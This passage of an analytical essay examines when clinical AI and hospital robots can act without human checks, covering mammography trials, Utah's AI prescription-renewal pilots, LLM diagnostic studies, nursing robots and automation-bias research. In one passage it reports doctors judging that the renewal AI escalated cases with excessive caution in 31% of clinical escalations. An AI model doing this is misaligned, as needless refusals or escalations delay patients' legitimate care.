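The program flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all 655 automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the final human decision matters.

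Letting the software clear low-scoring mammograms by itself would carry a different risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, tested two versions of Transpara on past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and a score of 9 or lower to the other 12.9%. In MASAI, a radiologist would still have looked at those lower-scoring mammograms, but a program that cleared everything below 10 would have missed the cancers. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers a 10, so an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

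The benefit also depends on how people and software share the work. In two other prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, one reader with AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two readers without it. Within MASAI, the gain rose from about 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, perhaps because the radiologists learned to work with the scores. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, concludes that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading. That seems right, but the conclusion is about radiologists using software, so it isn't evidence for using software alone.

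### Systems that act alone

Screening for diabetic retinopathy was an early case of software working autonomously. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software read photographs of the retina and gave a result at the point of care, without a specialist looking at the images. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which met the FDA targets set in advance.

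Suppose 200 out of 1,000 patients have disease that needs a specialist. The software would refer 174 of them and miss 26, and it would also refer about 74 of the 800 who don't need a specialist. The specialist who examines the referred patients would correct the false alarms, though these take up time and cause worry. Nobody would correct the 26 misses until the next screening. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon the next screening comes and what would have happened without the software. A specialist might have found some of the 26, but a patient who never gets an appointment with one is better off with the software.

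US public insurance may soon pay for more software of this kind. In July 2026, the agency that runs Medicare proposed a separate payment category for software-based clinical services, including retinal imaging AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm warns that each extra use of autonomous software costs very little, so paying a fee per use could increase spending without a clear link to better health.

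AI's role in prescribing is growing more slowly than some headlines suggest. In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to approve a programme in which AI helps renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity on Doctronic's website, then a chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can recommend another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and its list of about 190 drugs covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

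Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says patients do not need a doctor to approve each renewal. But in the pilot's first phase, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request. This was still the case in October, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported on the pilot. Utah has permitted a route to autonomous renewal, but Doctronic had not yet completed it.

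Three more Utah pilots followed on 5 October. August AI will handle renewals, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health will write first-time prescriptions for acne creams. At first, clinicians will review the output of all three before it takes effect. The state waived some of its own rules for these companies, but federal law still applies. Holland & Knight say the agreements do not shield anyone from liability. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene over Doctronic, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

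### What the renewal pilot has shown

In May, Utah's Department of Commerce released data from the first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot, TechTarget reports. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the clinical escalations. The state says nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months.

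A second doctor then reviewed only the recommendations the first had not approved. If a recommendation counts as sound when either doctor accepted it, the figure rises to 97%. This is less impressive than it looks, because the second review could only raise the agreement rate. To check for mistaken approvals too, the company would have needed a second doctor to review a sample of the renewals the first had approved. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

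The State of Utah makes a better point in slides for an advisory board, where it reports that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If two doctors would disagree on 9% of renewals anyway, an AI that agrees with doctors on 91% may be doing as well as any system could. But agreement only measures whether the AI makes the decision a doctor would make from the same chatbot transcript. If the patient forgot to mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the AI and the doctor can agree and both be wrong.

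The small number of cases is a further problem. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. (A system with serious error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making none in *n* cases, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.) For 250 cases the limit is about 1.2%, and at that rate 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors.

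Accounts of the pilot differ on what the figure of 250 counts. Healthesystems describes a first phase covering 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 whose renewals a doctor would review afterwards. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The difference is large, because with 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients in total would give little more than one patient per drug.

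In the later phases, doctors will check a sample. A 10% sample usually catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If ten patients in 10,000 receive a dangerous renewal, the sample has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them. Patients and pharmacists may report some of these cases, but only after somebody has noticed the harm.

The benefits are also uncertain. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from patients not taking their medicines, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. If he is right, a doctor's check that adds days to a renewal could do more harm than it prevents. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also cites provider shortages and costs that keep patients from renewing. But Utah had no robust evidence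 of benefit after the first three months and had put off measuring most outcomes until later phases, so nobody can yet compare the harm avoided by preventing delays with the harm from bad renewals.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt it. The American College of Physicians objected that a prescription renewal may require a doctor to consider new symptoms, laboratory results and interactions with other drugs, and may be when somebody notices that a condition has worsened. This is probably the best objection to automating renewals. But a busy doctor who approves a refill in ten seconds does none of that, so the objection is strongest where doctors use the request to review the patient.

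### When the model beats the doctor who uses it

The most striking evidence for autonomy appears at first to come from open-ended diagnosis. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

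A physician who copied the model's answers would have scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who used the model and kept their own judgement. Some of those physicians may have rejected good advice, and some may have asked poor questions. Either way, their contribution seems to have lowered the score on these cases. If this happened with real patients, a rule that a doctor must make the final decision would be hard to defend.

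At least one other randomised trial has tested open-ended diagnostic reasoning, although Sánchez calls the 2024 trial the only one. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors worked with an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, a better result for the partnership than in 2024. But the trial did not show that doctor and AI together did better than AI alone.

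In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients after diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and again did not clearly beat the model alone. Reviews published in 2026 found that clinicians using language models do better on average than clinicians alone, but the effect varied widely between studies and there was a substantial risk that journals had selectively published favourable results. On written cases, AI now seems to help doctors, but the evidence that doctors improve on the AI's own results is much weaker. The models have also improved since 2024. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a Harvard-led study in which a later OpenAI model, o1-preview, matched or surpassed physicians on tests that included emergency triage.

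None of this shows what would happen with patients. Before the model sees a written case, someone has examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which answers to include. That is much of the work of diagnosis, and the model doesn't have to do it. In a clinic, the patient may not mention the important symptom until the visit is almost over.

Published cases are also unusual. The 300 cases in Bokov and colleagues' own test come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and all have a known diagnosis. Many people who see a GP have something minor, or something that nobody will ever identify. A system that is good at naming rare diseases might send too many of these patients for scans. Test scores do not measure the scans, complications or weeks of worry.

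To get closer to practice, Hager and colleagues used 2,400 real cases to test whether models gathered information, interpreted laboratory results and followed treatment guidelines. As Bokov and colleagues report, accurate diagnosis did not guarantee adequate performance on these other tasks. The Hager study still used records, so the models' answers could not affect any patient. To justify removing the doctor's review, researchers would have to randomise patients to care with and without it, and follow their health.

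### When the check can go

The evidence suggests some conditions for letting a system act without a case-by-case check. The system has to receive the information the decision depends on, as it mostly does when the task is reading a photograph. Somebody must have measured the current version's error rate in patients like those who will use it, and in enough cases to reveal the rare errors that do serious harm. A wrong output should do little damage, or a later step should catch it in time. Doubtful cases need to go to a person who is available. Someone with the power to stop the system has to track results across all patients.

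A system's error rate should be judged against the care people would otherwise get, which may be no care. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* makes this argument for India, where a review of 66 studies estimated that 64.4% of people medicate themselves. The comparison can justify using a system that is worse than a good doctor, but only if its error rate is known.

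Acne cream is an easy case for letting software prescribe without a case-by-case check. Nolla's software scores the severity of a patient's acne from five photographs of the face and chooses from eight topical medicines. It excludes patients with severe acne and several higher-risk groups. The likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients can see if their skin gets worse, stop using the cream and message a doctor. A typical error does so little harm that a doctor's time is probably better spent elsewhere.

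Even here, the evidence is not yet available. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. To move to the next stage, the software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the agreement threshold. If only ten of the first 100 patients should be refused the drug, a system that catches all ten could still miss about a quarter of such patients in wider use. The state would do better to set a minimum number of these patients to review than a total number of prescriptions.

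Responsibility is also a problem. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. Once doctors review only a sample, that clinician may have to answer for a decision she never saw. A company that wants the check removed should accept liability for errors the check would have caught.

Anticoagulants, which slow clotting, are a hard case. They are on the list of drugs that Doctronic may renew, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, and they are dangerous for patients with ulcers or internal bleeding. Utah has already removed a drug for irregular heartbeat from the list after safety complaints. Whether to renew an anticoagulant can depend on a recent illness, a fall, a new painkiller or a blood test nobody has done, even when the request looks as routine as one for a blood-pressure pill. A pharmacy database contains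 little of this information. The chatbot can ask for it, but relies on the patient knowing what matters. An error can cause a major bleed before anyone reviews a monthly sample.

Refusing the renewal by default is also unsafe, because a patient who runs out of the drug may have a stroke. For these drugs, the software should collect the patient's history and latest test results and send them to a clinician for review the same day, which keeps the check and removes most of the delay.

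## The case for using robots to give clinical staff more time

Software that collects a patient's history and test results but leaves the renewal decision to a clinician saves her time. Supporters of hospital robots want the same arrangement for physical work. Robots would carry samples, fetch supplies, count pills, push beds and lift patients, and nurses and pharmacists would spend the time saved on patients and safety checks.

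In UCSF's *Robotic pharmacy aims to free the pharmacist, improve medication safety*, the dean of the university's pharmacy school said automated dispensing "frees pharmacists from the mechanical aspects of the practice". Some nurses hope robots will help them in a similar way. One nurse interviewed for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* said a robot could "help reserve our brain power for more critical things".

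This is the least contentious of the three positions, because nobody has to trust a machine with a diagnosis. It still assumes that hospitals can separate carrying and counting from checking, that robots save more staff time than they use up, and that managers leave that time with the staff instead of cutting posts.

### Effort, checks and judgement

The case for robots is strongest where they replace only effort, such as pushing an empty bed along a corridor. It is weaker where they replace a check, such as comparing a packet with an order, or a judgement, such as deciding whether a patient is well enough to go home.

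Many tasks combine routine work with a chance to notice errors. UCSF's dispensing robot counted tablets better than people did, but it also replaced a technician who might have questioned the strange order in 2013. A plan that listed the technician's job as "counting" would have left out this check.

Bedside work is even harder to divide between staff and robots. *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare* (Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes research with nurses on preventing falls in hospital bathrooms. The nurses valued helping a patient to the toilet as time with the patient, even though it looks like a chore, and wanted it made easier rather than handed to a robot. During the walk, a nurse can see whether the patient has become unsteady, breathless or confused.

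*Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that robots could replace 62% of direct nursing care, or 1.44 of the 2.32 hours each patient received per day. The study timed the care of 7,073 patients in six Chinese hospitals and matched the tasks to robots described in papers and patents, so the estimate depends heavily on how the tasks were classified.

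The largest item was ward rounds, at 0.53 hours, followed by psychological and social support. But nurses also use ward rounds to look for signs that something is wrong. Leaving out the rounds reduces the replaceable share from 62% to about 39%, and even that is only right if robots can provide psychological and social support. Only 15.6% of the robots were in use and 71.9% were still being designed, so the 62% is based mostly on proposed robots.

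The table separates the effort each kind of machine replaces from the checks that may disappear with it.

| Machine | Effort it replaces | Check it may also displace | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Walking with drugs, samples and linen | A glance at the label, or at the patient on arrival | Load it, send it, unload it and put things away |
| Dispensing robot | Finding and counting tablets | Doubt about an odd quantity | Stock the drugs, review orders and collect packets |
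| Bed mover | Pushing empty beds | Very little | Prepare beds and move any that hold a patient |
| Lifting robot | Bearing a patient's weight | Feeling that the patient is weaker or in pain | Position the patient and watch |
| Monitoring robot | Walking to each room | A look at the person in bed | Answer alerts |

In *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Benjamin Georgadarellis and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that robots are best suited to background roles for now. Their observer spent 53 hours watching staff on several units of a New England hospital. The team identified 78 barriers to using robots, including unpredictable patients and machines that do not keep pace with the work.

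### The robots and the work around them

Delivery robots mostly do background work. Moxi, a wheeled robot from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, was in 25 American hospitals in February 2026, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles has three, which move linen and fetch medicines and patients' belongings. The business news site PYMNTS reports that HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from Relay Robotics to carry specimens, drugs and equipment.

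People still work at both ends of a robot's delivery trip. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot in a Chinese hospital that can carry infusions to four departments in one trip. Pharmacy staff pack the infusions by ward, load them into the robot's boxes and enter the destinations on a screen.

A robot can also shift work from one group of staff to another. The review *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes a study of TUG, a robot that pulls a medication cart. TUG shortened the average time between the pharmacy receiving an order and sending it out by 29.6%, and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. But the technicians who used to deliver the drugs had also sorted them and put them away on the ward. Nurses now had to do that, and resented it, so the pharmacy gained time partly by adding to the nurses' work. TUG also didn't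 carry controlled drugs or medicines needed immediately, so the hospital still needed people to deliver them.

The case for robots is clearer when they move empty hospital beds, because with no patient in the bed, there is little for anyone to notice on the way. NEURA Robotics launched a healthcare unit on 30 September 2026 with a robot that does this job. Hospitals lease the robot for a fixed monthly fee.

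Pharmacy robots save more labour but raise harder questions about checking. At UCSF, seven technicians used to gather drugs, supervised by three or four pharmacists. Five years after the robots arrived, the programme's director told KQED that she needed at most two technicians to work with them (*Robots Are Now Handling Pills*). People still filled the canisters the robots picked from, so a filling mistake could reach many patients unless a later scan caught it.

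In care homes, robots also lift people and monitor them. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot called Hug. More than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, but most refused to use Hug, Wright told Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one said the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

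Managers seem keener. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, surveyed more than 700 managers of Japanese nursing homes in January 2020, and 87.6% agreed that lifting robots of this type reduce workers' physical burden. Both accounts could be true, because the robots can reduce strain on staff who are willing to use them, but managers' opinions are poor evidence that staff are willing.

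Monitoring robots, which detect when a resident has fallen or got out of bed, save staff some walking. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used the robots said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits benefit both the night staff and the residents, who can sleep undisturbed. But a carer who enters the room might notice a fever or a strange smell that a fall detector would miss.

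Humanoid robots have made the least progress. Wright's care home also tried Pepper, a humanoid meant to entertain residents, but he says the home's attempts to adopt its three care robots failed. AFP's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital that can stand in for a doctor working remotely, bring a patient water or guide them to treatment.

A Dutch hospital tried Furhat, a talking robot with a projected face, with 21 osteoarthritis patients and seven professionals, according to IO+'s *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (2026). Participants generally found its information accurate, but the clinicians thought it packed too much advice into one sentence. The trial tested whether people would accept the robot, and further studies would be needed to show that it saves time.

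### How much time robots save

The largest claims come from the companies that sell the robots. Ambyon, a Dutch firm whose transport robot is in four institutions, says the robot saves each healthcare professional more than an hour a day, according to IO+'s *A robot that 'makes' time* (2026). Arrive AI, which makes specimen robots, says a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre used to spend at least 90 minutes a day walking to the laboratory.

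NEURA projects that one bed robot can return more than 1,300 staff hours a year to patient care, or roughly three and a half hours a day. That is about 0.7 of a full-time post, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. The gain would be worthwhile for a large hospital, but the figure is the company's forecast for a new product.

The forecast also needs to subtract the time that staff spend on the robot. As an invented example, suppose it makes 20 trips a day, and each takes three minutes of staff time to request the robot, clear a doorway or put the bed in its final position. That comes to an hour a day, or 365 hours a year, and reduces the gain to 935 hours, about half a post. If porters used to push the beds, the robot would save porters' time, and nurses would gain none unless the hospital gave the porters other work that nurses now do.

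Nurses do a lot of carrying that robots might take over. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* (Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues, 2024) recorded 1,830 transports by nurses in two rural Bavarian clinics. These figures don't show what happens once a robot is in use.

There is little independent evidence on whether robots give clinical staff more time. Tulk Jesso and colleagues report that reviewers found no peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for either TUG or Moxi, although both are in many American hospitals. The reviewers missed the TUG study, but their finding seems closer to the truth for Moxi. Georgadarellis and colleagues cite a pilot in which Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than people, but the human times were anecdotal estimates from staff. Moxi also reportedly travelled 298 miles in the pilot, but we can't infer from that how far nurses would have walked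 without it.

Tulk Jesso and colleagues also looked at nurses' Reddit posts about the robots, which were very negative about Moxi and neutral about TUG. Annoyed people are probably more likely to post, so this is weak evidence too. Reinoud Bokkers, a radiologist in Groningen whose hospital uses robots to transport goods, mop floors and distribute medicines, told a panel, "We have no real proof that it works" (IO+, *Can robots help hospitals treat ten times more patients?*, 2026).

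The most useful measurement is of automated dispensing cabinets, stationary machines that store drugs near the patient and use lights to guide the nurse to the right one. Metsämuuronen, Kokki and colleagues (2020), in *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, timed nurses at a Finnish hospital a year before it installed the cabinets and again a year after.

| Minutes per eight-hour shift in the operating unit | Before | After |
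|---|---|---|
| Dispensing and preparing drugs | 55 | 23 |
| Caring for and monitoring patients during operations | 243 | 272 |

Nurses saved 32 minutes and spent 29 more with patients, as supporters of automation hope. They left the operating theatre to fetch drugs in one of eight operations, compared with seven of eleven before. But the observer followed only one nurse a day for five days in each period, and the hospital moved into a new building between the two periods. In intensive care, the cabinets made little difference to how nurses spent their time.

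The nurses also skipped some checks. They were supposed to scan each drug's barcode as they took it out, but in a later survey, 48% of those from the operating unit said they did so at most 20% of the time. Scanning every drug would have taken some of the 32 minutes. Hospitals should measure how much time a machine saves when staff do the safety steps properly.

Some robots create extra work for staff. Wright saw care workers cleaning, storing, updating and moving the robots, which took time away from talking with residents. His evidence comes from one care home, but a survey by Huang and colleagues, summarised in *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, also linked the effort nurses spent keeping robots running to greater time pressure and more missed care. The link with time pressure was modest, and a survey cannot show that the robots caused it.

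The burden may be heaviest for short-staffed teams. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* reports that these teams struggled to find time for training, troubleshooting and coordinating a shared robot. *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* describes a robot that moved slowly, sometimes needed several attempts at a task, and relied on nurses to assign each job. Nurses could accept these limitations for fetching items, but were more cautious about medicines.

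Wright's care home did eventually buy robots. They were vacuum cleaners, and they did a job that the care workers did not want.

### Where the saved time goes

A robot that saves staff time may not give patients more of it. The hospital can use the saved hours for care, but it can also admit more patients or employ fewer people. Casey Wilbert, an executive at Rochester Regional Health in New York, told CBS News that "one of the great things about the robots is you're not paying overtime". Saving on overtime is a sensible goal for a hospital, but it is different from giving staff more time with patients.

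The price of the robots adds to the pressure. Serve Robotics expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that uses Moxi, PYMNTS reports. If a nursing assistant costs $60,000 a year (an invented figure), that would pay for roughly three to seven of them. The health economist Sopany Saing warned on the Dutch panel that saving time does not always save money and pays off only if staff use the time. A hospital under financial strain may find it easier to recover the fee by leaving posts empty.

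UCSF did better, at least by its own account. The robot removed one safety check, but the hospital used the labour it saved to strengthen another. It moved the pharmacy technicians it no longer needed to other work, such as asking patients what medicines they take. That can be a safety check because a pharmacist cannot spot a dangerous combination if one of the drugs is missing from the record.

The broadest evidence on staffing comes from Japanese nursing homes. Eggleston and colleagues analysed 857 of them in 2017, when 26% used some kind of robot. Homes that buy robots may already be larger or better run, so simply comparing them with other homes could mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in how many robots per nursing home each prefecture planned to subsidise. These differences affected how many homes bought robots but, the researchers argue, had no other effect on staffing.

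By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. Robots also made managers less likely to report trouble keeping staff. This is good evidence against the fear that robots simply replace carers, but I trust the direction of these effects more than their size.

The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people. That is a lot to attribute to machines subsidized by at most about $1,000 each. The simple comparison showed only 3% to 8% more staff.

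All of the increase was among non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and often work part-time. The survey recorded how many people worked in each home but not their hours. If a home with 42 care workers replaced six full-timers with twelve half-timers, it would have 48 care workers but the same number of hours of care. Eggleston and colleagues accept that staffing per resident may have risen or fallen. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found that robots reduced regular nurses' monthly wages. The researchers thought this was consistent with a lighter burden of care, but it could also mean that nurses were paid for fewer hours.

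In a second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) followed homes between 2020 and 2022 and found that as robots took on more tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" work. Their summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people per home. This figure is more believable, but the study cannot establish that the robots caused the change.

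Residents mostly seemed to benefit. Homes with robots used restraints less, and ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer night-time falls. However, robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. Lee told Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute that robot use was also associated with less demand for experienced workers. This is worrying for safety, because an experienced carer is probably the most likely to notice that a resident is not quite herself.

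The time robots save can go back into patient care, as it did in the Finnish operating unit, but this isn't guaranteed. A hospital could find out whether it happens by comparing staff hours per patient, and how staff spend those hours, before and after the robots arrive. It would also have to count the errors staff catch, because staff who have more time with patients won't necessarily spend it checking for errors.

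### Where the three positions disagree on the facts

People who want a clinician to check every important decision assume that clinicians notice when a machine is wrong. If they rarely do, the case for letting proven systems act alone is stronger. The case for using robots to give staff more time also depends on whether clinicians notice errors, because extra time makes patients safer only if a nurse uses it to catch errors she would otherwise have missed.

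They also disagree about whether clinicians keep their skills once machines do the work. Clinicians need to stay in practice at checking doses, but not at pushing beds. Some hospital staff already worry about losing skills. A participant in one of the studies reviewed in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* said, "If robots help us to do the clinical tasks, we'll reduce nurses' clinical skills." Autonomous systems raise the same problem, because someone still needs the skills to handle the doubtful cases they pass on.

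People also disagree about whether a person can take over from a robot in time. When a delivery robot gets stuck in a lift, somebody can usually walk to the pharmacy instead. A surgeon whose robot stops mid-operation has far less time, and a rule requiring human supervision is of little use if the human cannot act in time.

Finally, care has to continue when machines fail. Power and cart faults sometimes put TUG out of service, and a pharmacy robot can fail as well. A hospital can call five technicians back to gather drugs by hand only if it moved them to other duties instead of cutting their posts to pay for the robot. The technicians must also remember how to do the work and be able to reach the drugs.

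## Whether clinicians notice when the machine is wrong

A clinician can miss a machine's error in two ways. She can follow a wrong suggestion, as when software flags a harmless shadow as suspicious and she orders a biopsy. She can also overlook something the software failed to flag, such as a tumour she would have noticed without the software. A wrong suggestion gives her something to disagree with, but when the software flags nothing, she has to find the problem herself.

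### Following a wrong suggestion

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with help from a simulation that they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

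| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled incorrectly, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

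Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no readings without AI, so it shows that suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, but not how much wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy compared with no suggestion. If they would have graded 60% correctly by themselves (an invented figure), correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

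A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, makes that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the scans unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% when they could see the AI's mark. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so one or two suggestible people could account for much of the difference.

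Experience also helped in a study of 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose what to do next. Early-stage residents chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the estimate agreed with expert opinion and 45.3% when it did not. Advanced residents chose correctly 90.7% and 89.3% of the time. The early-stage residents' median confidence in the AI fell from 4 out of 5 to 3 when the estimate was wrong, but many of them followed it anyway.

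Residents resisted bad advice better than the radiologists with 15 years' experience, probably because the residents read written reports instead of mammograms. The reports already described the lump, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a resident who understood the description could see that the estimate did not fit. With a real mammogram, much of the difficulty is working out what the lump looks like.

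Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount whichever source they had. Some of what looks like excessive trust in AI is probably how people take advice when they are unsure.

### Missing what the machine did not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested the second kind of failure with a real AI product, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms with it six weeks later. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the software would often be wrong. It missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 mammograms from women without cancer.

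The software missed 14 cancers. A typical reader found ten of them when working alone, but only five or six when using the software (median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%).

The readers had some reason to be reassured when the software marked nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a patch of tissue is cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless patches. If the patch has no mark, the chance of cancer falls to 10%. A sensible reader would therefore worry less, and would sometimes be wrong. But a 10% chance of cancer is normally still a good reason to call a woman back, so readers should still have called women back for most of the cancers they had spotted on their own.

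The readers handled false alarms better. Working alone, they correctly cleared only 21% of the 14 healthy cases. With the AI they cleared 39%, even though it had marked something as suspicious on every one. The suspicion score beside each mark may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three AI marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when working alone, but only two did after seeing these low scores.

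Another possibility is that the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain why they recalled fewer women with missed cancers and fewer healthy women. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed. A general reluctance would also have lowered detection of the cancers that the software flagged correctly, so checking those cases could help separate the two explanations.

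The eye-tracking results are less dramatic than the fall in sensitivity. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. That difference seems too small to explain four or five lost detections, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers used good judgement with false alarms but tended to be misled when the AI missed a cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The aneurysm study is consistent with her point about false alarms. Experience seems to protect clinicians better against false alarms than against missed findings, so senior staff may not reliably catch what the software overlooks.

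One response is to make the software flag more. Taib's team wants vendors to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But the median reading took 34 seconds when the software showed four or more marks and 25 seconds when it showed none, so extra marks take readers' attention away from searching.

### How often bad advice overturns a good answer

Some studies found much smaller figures. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

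These figures measure something different from the mammography results, which is why they look milder. In most cases the AI is right or the clinician was already wrong, so bad advice cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study of dermatology questions, illustrates the difference. In it, 46 physicians answered questions alone, looked at a language model's answer and its sources, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

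| | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

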